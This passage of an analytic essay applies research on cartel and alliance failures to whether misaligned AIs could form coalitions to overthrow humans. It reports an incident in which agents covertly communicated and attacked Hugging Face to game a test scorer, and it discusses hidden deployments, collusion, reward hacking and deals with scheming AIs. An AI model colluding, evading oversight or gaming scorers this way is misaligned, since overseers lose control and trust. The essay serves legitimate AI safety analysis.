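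But a member may confess because the cartel is no longer worth keeping. Shell applied for leniency in the wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members had failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg. The French firm Rhône-Poulenc, under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, another feed additive, but not about one in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join and was growing, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market.

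Other confessions fit the rule better. A member of the laminated tubes cartel asked for amnesty because it wanted to sell in the United States, which the cartel agreement prohibited. Enforceable terms would have kept it out of that market. If half of the amnesty cases were like the wax cartel and half like the laminated tubes cartel, commitment problems would account for about 18% of the 79 endings, not counting the cases that grew out of other investigations.

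Preventing every defection would therefore have prolonged these cartels only moderately. The 81 cartels operated for a total of 654 years, or one ending for every 8.1 years. Without the 23 endings from cheating or amnesty, and with the other causes as frequent as before, there would have been one for every 11.3 years.

### Newcomers and changing conditions

Levenstein and Suslow's earlier review, which covers cartels from many periods and under different laws, also gives cheating a smaller role. It concludes that cartels fail most often because new producers enter the market or because members can't agree on how to adjust their deal when conditions change. Case studies are better evidence for this than studies of many cartels at once, in which it is hard to separate the causes.

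Promises among cartel members cannot bind a firm that never joined. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up in 1994, after Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. A cartel could try to bring newcomers in, but each one takes a share of the profit, and some refuse to join, as Monsanto did.

Failures to renegotiate are harder to classify. Better commitment would not have settled what the wax producers should charge. But if members knew that their terms would hold, they might agree on more of them in advance. The specialty graphite cartel had provisions for changes in exchange rates, and it once decided on an emergency price increase of 5–10% in particular countries. Such provisions help only with changes that members can foresee.

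Bargaining problems and entry by outsiders also occur at different stages. Bargaining sometimes gets easier as a cartel gains experience, and some industries formed one cartel after another, each lasting longer. The risk of entry grows with time, because high prices give outsiders a reason to build factories. Coalitions that last long enough to learn to bargain may therefore be more likely to fail for reasons that no agreement among members can prevent.

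### Wars sorted by cause

Studies that sort wars by cause are harder to use. Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) compares overconfidence, leaders' domestic interests, and commitment problems that arise when power is shifting. Weisiger concludes that overconfident states usually learn their mistake quickly and settle, while the most destructive wars tend to come from commitment problems. If so, commitment problems could cause a minority of wars but a large share of the deaths. Counting coalition failures may similarly understate how much commitment problems matter in the coalitions with the most at stake.

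Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) instead sorts wars by motive and finds that states fought for standing more often than for security. But we can't tell from the motive alone whether a binding deal could have prevented the war. Two states competing for standing may both insist on first place, which is a conflict of interest, or each may be willing to share it but fear that the other would not.

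Both books are about enemies who failed to settle. Wars between former partners are more relevant here, and Phillips and Wolford found them in 12 of 26 winning coalitions. They also found that shifts in power made such wars more likely, which suggests commitment problems, but they did not classify the 12 by cause.

The Balkan League shows how uncertain such a classification would be. If the tsar had been able to enforce the treaty of 1912, Serbia would have had to hand over the land it had promised Bulgaria, and Bulgaria would have had no reason to attack. The coding rule would therefore count the league's collapse as a commitment problem. But Serbia had counted on gaining an Adriatic coast. If it had known that the treaty would bind it even without the coast, it might have insisted on terms that gave it more of Macedonia in that case, and Bulgaria might have refused.

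### Coalitions missing from the records

Levenstein and Suslow's sample contains only convicted cartels, so it is bound to include many that the authorities ended and miss many that cheating ended early. Suppose there were as many unprosecuted cartels as prosecuted ones, and that cheating and outside competition ended them in the same proportions as they ended 13 cartels in the sample. Cheating would then be the main cause of 27% of all endings instead of 8%, and cheating and amnesty together would account for 38% instead of 29%.

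Coalitions that never formed are a bigger gap in the data. If Leeds is right that leaders rarely sign alliances they expect to break, the treaties on record are mostly ones their signers expected to keep. Leaders who expected betrayal would not have signed, and no dataset includes their decisions. For example, if 100 coalitions form and 30 fail, 10 of them for lack of commitment, then commitment problems cause a third of the failures. If another 30 never form, 20 of them because the partners feared betrayal, the share rises to 30 of 60, or half. Nobody knows the real numbers. Some would-be partners also stay apart because they want different things or never learn of each other.

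Overlapping causes, by contrast, lead a researcher who blames betrayal wherever it occurs to overestimate what better commitment could achieve. The vitamin B2 cartel suffered from both cheating and Chinese competition, and Levenstein and Suslow judged that the competition ended it. Suppose a plot has a 30% chance of failing through betrayal and, independently, a 30% chance of failing through discovery, so that its overall chance of failure is 51%. Betrayal would occur in 59% of the failures, but preventing it would avert only 41% of them, because the authorities would have discovered the other plots anyway.

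### A plausible range

Commitment problems probably account for 20% to 60% of coalition failures. The lower end is close to the cartel figure of 18%, which includes cheating and half of the amnesty cases. The upper end comes from the higher estimate based on the alliance data. The alliance figures are probably too high for failures in general, since they omit coalitions that failed even though every member was loyal. The cartel figures are probably too low, since they omit many early collapses.

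The range is wide partly because it depends heavily on a few judgements. Counting amnesty as defection adds 21 percentage points to the cartel share. Assuming that enforcement would have prevented half of the broken defence commitments after 1945, rather than a fifth, adds 18 points to the alliance share. Coalitions that never formed could push the true figure above 60%, and the records can't rule this out.

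The share of failures that are commitment problems also depends on the kind of coalition. It is probably higher where keeping a promise leaves one side helpless, as in the civil wars Walter studied, and lower where an opponent is good at finding out what the members are doing without an informer among them.

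## How large the AI advantage would be

If commitment problems cause 20% to 60% of coalition failures, the size of the AI advantage depends on how many of those failures AIs could avoid. The argument that they could avoid a great many comes mainly from Wei Dai. In a short 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging their goals.

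Dai thought this undermined a hopeful argument by Robin Hanson, who had compared a future run by machines to a country where one retires. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argued that if AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws, so trying to carry today's legal institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile.

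Dai also argued that if people can shut an AI down or change how it works, it seemingly can't merge with an AI that nobody can shut down or change. A developer that keeps control of its AI might therefore put it at a disadvantage, which made Dai pessimistic about some approaches to safety. More hopefully, human control also makes AI coalitions harder to form while it lasts, because an AI can't promise much if its developer may retrain it next month.

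Dai was writing about AIs in general, not about plots. To show that misaligned AIs would have a large advantage in building coalitions against humans, the argument needs four premises:

1. Weak commitment is a large part of what holds coalitions back.
2. AIs can bind themselves to one another better than people can.
3. Humans can neither use the same methods nor join the AIs' agreement.
4. AIs gain this ability early enough to affect the outcome.

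### Is commitment the main obstacle?

One reader objected to Dai that people often fail to cooperate because they can't agree on how to divide the gains, as when two children fight over a toy. Dai answered that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Employees of a large company would gain if everyone stopped shirking and playing politics, but nobody can enforce such a deal. Academics can enforce an agreement to reward published papers but not one to reward work on the most important problems, so researchers often chase publications.

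Both of Dai's examples come from inside organisations, whose members have already agreed on the terms of working together. Cartels have to keep renegotiating their terms, and they often fail because members can't agree on new ones. Dai is probably right about companies, but that does not tell us much about how rival AIs would divide a world they had seized.

Attackers who are strong enough may also win without trusting each other. In 1520, during the war against the Aztecs, Hernán Cortés had to fight a Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. In Peru, the followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro fought a civil war while the Inca ruler Manco was still in revolt. The Spaniards conquered both empires anyway, with the help of local allies. More reliable agreements among the Spaniards would have added little to their chances. Such agreements would matter most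 to AIs that could defeat humans together but not separately.

### Would AIs commit better?

The usual objection to merging and mutual inspection is that the goals of today's AIs are encoded in large networks that nobody can read. Dai's broader reply is that designers can explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution has, and that some of those minds will be much better than people at coordinating, by whatever method. Dai expects such minds to win out eventually because coordination is a competitive advantage.

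A critic answered that evolution has not made animals reliably cooperative, although cooperation would spare them many fights, because an animal that takes the benefits without cooperating itself does even better. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure it is mutual. That answers the critic, but the argument then depends on such a mechanism being available, and the general argument doesn't establish when one will be. Hanson remains unconvinced. *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* reproduces a passage in which he calls it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system.

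Other critics accept that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people but expect the ability to grow gradually, as human cooperation has over the past few centuries. On this view, some AIs will coordinate better than others, and when people first hand over real power, even the best will be only modestly better than humans. AI coalitions would gain power slowly enough for people to notice and pull back, and humans would never face a perfectly united group of AIs while humans were still in charge.

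But cooperation could increase suddenly even if commitment improves gradually. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a tiny rise in transparency was enough to make full cooperation possible. A's inspections of B deter betrayal only if they catch it more than half the time, so an improvement from 45% to 55% would matter much more than one from 20% to 40%. Pairs of real AIs would have different thresholds, which would smooth the change somewhat. Still, people who watched only the steady improvement in AI inspection tools could be surprised by how suddenly coalitions formed.

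### Could humans join the deal, or break it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks humans can't join agreements among superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which misaligned AIs kill nearly everyone. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden wrote that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. GideonF was less sure, because one AI might prefer to help humans defeat two others in return for, say,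 80% of all future resources, instead of splitting everything three ways.

These numbers support GideonF's view. Suppose the three AIs have a 60% chance of winning together and would share equally. Each then expects 20% of everything, so a human offer of 80% is better if the AI thinks humans are more than 25% likely to keep the promise. But humans would keep only 20% for themselves, and Finnveden thought it unlikely that they would credibly offer so much.

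Thane Ruthenis raised a more basic objection, that people could neither enforce nor verify a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would give them tools with flaws they couldn't find. This objection seems right for an AI far beyond human understanding, but it is less persuasive for an AI that only informs on other AIs, because people can check some of what it tells them, such as where a hidden copy is running.

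Tom Davidson asked why AIs would collude with each other instead of with some group of humans. A single faction of AIs that sided with humans could expose all the rest. Finnveden supported offering deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. If the AIs were much smarter than people, widely deployed and eager for resources, they would probably find ways to communicate. If they were capable enough, humans might also be unable to judge their arguments about which of them was misaligned.

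Davidson replied that AIs would be at best as good at communicating with each other as with people. He added that humans could use legal institutions they are committed to upholding, while an AI that planned to break the law and lie its way to power would give its partners reason to doubt its promises. He compared this to revolutionaries who turn on one another after undermining the rule of law. He thought humans had the advantage in making deals, even against a superintelligent AI, but he was unsure, partly because AIs might have ways of committing themselves that people didn't know about or refused to use.

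Finnveden answered that the AIs would try to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. He also thought that even if a credible offer of a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover, the chance that humans would make it was below 50%. Davidson accepted that humans might well fail to pursue useful deals, but pointed out that a few people could make a payment without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden thought a few people would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights, or any other power that didn't depend on human goodwill, without a government's help.

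Davidson and Finnveden disagree partly about what AIs would want. Suppose a plot has a 30% chance of success and would give each member a third of all resources. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount expects 10% of the total from joining, so humans would have to offer it more than that. If an AI's satisfaction instead rises with the square root of what it owns, a guaranteed 3% would be worth as much to it as joining the plot. Davidson argued that humans could satisfy this second kind of AI with a small share of resources, and Finnveden agreed that their offers would work better on it than on the first kind.

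Finnveden's remark about bargaining power seems weaker on reflection, because winners of past wars also wanted to keep enough power to protect themselves from their partners, and many failed. AIs that grow at different speeds would find this even harder. His doubt about whether humans would make an offer is harder to answer, because it concerns human competence more than whether a deal would make sense.

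### Proposals to pay misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making such offers early, to misaligned AIs that have no good chance of taking over themselves but could help people stop more dangerous ones later. One of its authors summarised the proposal as paying misaligned AIs to reveal that they are misaligned. An AI that could seize power would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option.

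Suppose seizing power is worth 100 to an AI and failing is worth 0. An AI with a 2% chance of success expects 2 from trying. If it thinks humans are 50% likely to keep their word, it should accept any offer worth more than 4. An AI with a 60% chance of success would need an offer worth more than 120, which is more than seizing power is worth. Distrust therefore increases the offer needed for any deal and makes a deal with a strong AI impossible.

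AIs have good reason to distrust offers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI sees and remembers, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. An AI that has received many false offers has little reason to believe the next one, so the post argues that people should sometimes refrain from lying to AIs.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay it later if they could verify that it had complied and that it would spend the money acceptably. Nardo separates the question of whether humans can make credible commitments from the question of whether those commitments would motivate an AI. As with a ruler who promises to pay an informer later, the humans could break their promise once the AI had done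 its part.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* prefers deals that the parties can complete and verify soon. This seems sensible, but it limits what people can offer, because a payment that an AI can use at once, such as computing time, may also help it escape or plot. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what a deal would involve and whether the idea deserves consideration.

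### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software, and had accidentally included some impossible exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

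The investigators' account gives no indication that the agents could bind one another, yet some risked failing their own exercises to produce information for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents often pressed each other to make these sacrifices and that several volunteers ended their runs early. She found that agents did not free ride and were often eager to work on the shared projects.

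The attack suggests that similar AI systems can coordinate on a large scale without binding agreements. It is much weaker evidence about coalitions of AIs with different aims. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the main participant was an internal OpenAI model and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents therefore seem to have been copies of one network working on different exercises.

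The agents also faced an easier problem than A and B do. A trick for fooling the scorer is as useful to the second agent as to the first, so they had nothing to compete for. There is no sign that anyone offered them a reward for informing, and the investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched communicated, although many of the others may never have found the message board. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

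Copies of one model may therefore avoid most commitment problems without the methods Dai and Leskelä discuss, though AIs from different developers might still need those methods.

### Would the ability arrive in time?

Cotra thinks little time may remain. Compared with publicly known cases from about six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or read answer files, the attack feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company. That deployment could then draw in newer models and slowly gain control of the company. Her forecast is a personal judgement, and a jump between two points does not show how fast the next jump will come.

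The path Cotra describes needs copies and successors to cooperate, but it doesn't need a treaty between rivals. Agreements between dissimilar AIs would probably come later because, as Leskelä noted, early systems might be bad at making them credible. A merger requires a method for building an AI with exactly the chosen goals. If people had that method, they could use it to build AIs that share human goals, and there would be far fewer misaligned AIs.

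So AIs would have to find the method first and keep it secret. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, commented under Kokotajlo's post that to take over, AIs would have to stop humans from discovering how the AIs check one another's goals. He thought superintelligences could probably do this, but that AIs only somewhat more capable than people might find it a serious constraint, especially if they had to hide the method for a long time.

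The AIs might instead agree to merge after defeating humans, when they could work openly. But until then the agreement would be only a promise. It would face the last-move problem, because an AI that found itself ahead after the victory could refuse to merge.

### A worked estimate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the AI advantage in building coalitions. A simple formula at least shows what it depends on. Let *F* be the share of coalitions that fail when their members have only human methods, *c* the share of those failures due to commitment problems, and *e* the share of the commitment failures that AI methods would prevent. If AI coalitions were otherwise like human ones, their success rate would be

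1 − *F*(1 − *ce*).

Suppose half of human coalitions fail and AI methods would prevent 80% of the failures caused by commitment problems. The success rate would rise from 50% to 60% if commitment problems cause a quarter of failures, and to 80% if they cause three-quarters. The table keeps *F* at 50% and uses the range of 20% to 60% for *c* and three guesses for *e*.

| Share of failures due to commitment problems (*c*) | *e* = 20% | *e* = 50% | *e* = 80% |
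|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| 40% | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 60% | 56% | 65% | 74% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. The least certain is *e*, because there is hardly any evidence for its value. For copies of one model, *e* could be close to 100% if the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack carries over to higher stakes. For early AIs with unrelated designs, *e* could even be negative, because they can hide copies of themselves and may misread each other more often than people do. If they had 20% more commitment failures than people, and *c* were 40%, their success rate would be 46%.

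The gain is the product of *F*, *c* and *e*, so a high failure rate produces a large gain only if commitment problems cause enough of the failures. If 95% of plots against a strong opponent fail, *c* is 40% and *e* is 50%, the success rate would rise from 5% to 24%. But such plots often fail because the opponent is strong. If commitment problems caused only 5% of the failures and *e* stayed at 50%, the success rate would rise to about 7%.

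The formula also leaves out coalitions that never form. Suppose 100 groups could plot, fear of betrayal stops 60 of them, and half of the other 40 succeed. If better commitment raises the success rate to 60% and persuades 20 more groups to try, 36 succeed instead of 20. The number of successful plots rises by 80%, even though the success rate rises by only 10 points. The 20 new groups might succeed less often than this, since groups with poor prospects have the most reason to hold back.

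### Larger coalitions

Better commitment may matter more in larger groups, where a single traitor can ruin everyone. If each of ten members is 90% likely to stay loyal, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten stay loyal is 35%. If each is 98% likely, the chance is 82%. Going from 90% to 98% cuts each member's chance of betrayal from 10% to 2%, the same 80% reduction as before.

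| Members | All loyal if each is 90% reliable | All loyal if each is 98% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

A coalition of 50 people who are each 90% reliable would have almost no chance of holding together, while one of 50 AIs that are each 98% reliable would hold together more than a third of the time. If reliability were all that mattered, the main advantage of AIs would be their ability to form coalitions too large for people.

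The assumption of independence exaggerates this advantage. Abram Demski pointed out in the comments under Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of AI companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Their AIs might therefore tend to stay loyal or betray together. If all ten members always make the same choice, a group whose members are 90% reliable holds 90% of the time. Raising their reliability to 98% then adds only 8 percentage points, instead of the 47 it would add if their choices were independent.

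An intermediate case may be more realistic. Suppose half of each member's 10% chance of betrayal comes from something that would turn all ten at once, such as a human offer that appeals to every copy. The coalition then holds together 55% of the time. If each member is 98% reliable and half of the remaining risk is still shared, it holds 89% of the time. The gain of 34 points is large, but smaller than it would be if the risks were independent. Human conspirators also share reasons for loyalty or betrayal, so assuming independence probably makes large human coalitions look less likely to hold than they are.

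If the AIs are copies, humans could also take advantage of their shared reasons. People could try thousands of offers on one copy until it accepted one, and that offer would probably work on the others. But this kind of testing makes AIs doubt that real offers are genuine.

The AI advantage also depends on whether a coalition needs every member to stay loyal. One informer may be enough to expose a secret plot, but a coalition that already acts openly can often survive losing a member. If a ten-member coalition can survive one defection, it holds 74% of the time when each member is 90% reliable and 98% of the time when each is 98% reliable. AIs would gain less from better commitment in this case than when everyone must stay loyal, because the less reliable group already does well.

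### If humans adopt the tools

The estimates so far assume that only the AIs improve, but humans who oppose them also need a coalition. Companies have to agree not to race ahead, and governments have to enforce the same limits. Suppose the AIs win only if their coalition holds and the human one falls apart, and each coalition has a 50% chance of holding. The AIs then win 25% of the time. If better commitment tools raise the AI coalition's chance of holding to 66%, as in the middle row of the first table, the AIs win 33% of the time. If humans gain as much from the same tools, their coalition falls apart only 34% of the time, and the AIs win 22% of the time, slightly less often than if neither side had the tools.

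Humans probably would not gain as much. They can use software contracts, automatic deposits and AI mediators, but nobody can inspect their minds, and a new government can break its predecessor's promises. However, most human agreements concern things that machines can help to monitor, such as the number of chips in a data centre. Verifying these would help governments make commitments to each other even if politicians' intentions remained unknown.

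Humans could also use better commitment to break up the opposing coalition. If they could make believable offers to AIs, and these reduced the reliability of each of ten members from 98% to 95%, the chance that all ten stayed loyal would fall from 82% to 60%. At 90% reliability, it would fall to 35%. Finnveden's doubt matters most here. If humans are only 40% likely to make offers good enough to bring each member down to 90%, and members otherwise stay at 98%, the chance that the coalition holds is still 63%.

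The same tools would help human conspirators. A reader commenting on an article by Forethought, a research organisation, warned that AI systems that help people coordinate would also make collusion highly efficient, and asked who would control those systems. If misaligned AIs ran the mediators through which governments negotiated, they would learn each side's fears and the concessions it was willing to make, and could use that knowledge to keep the human coalition from forming.
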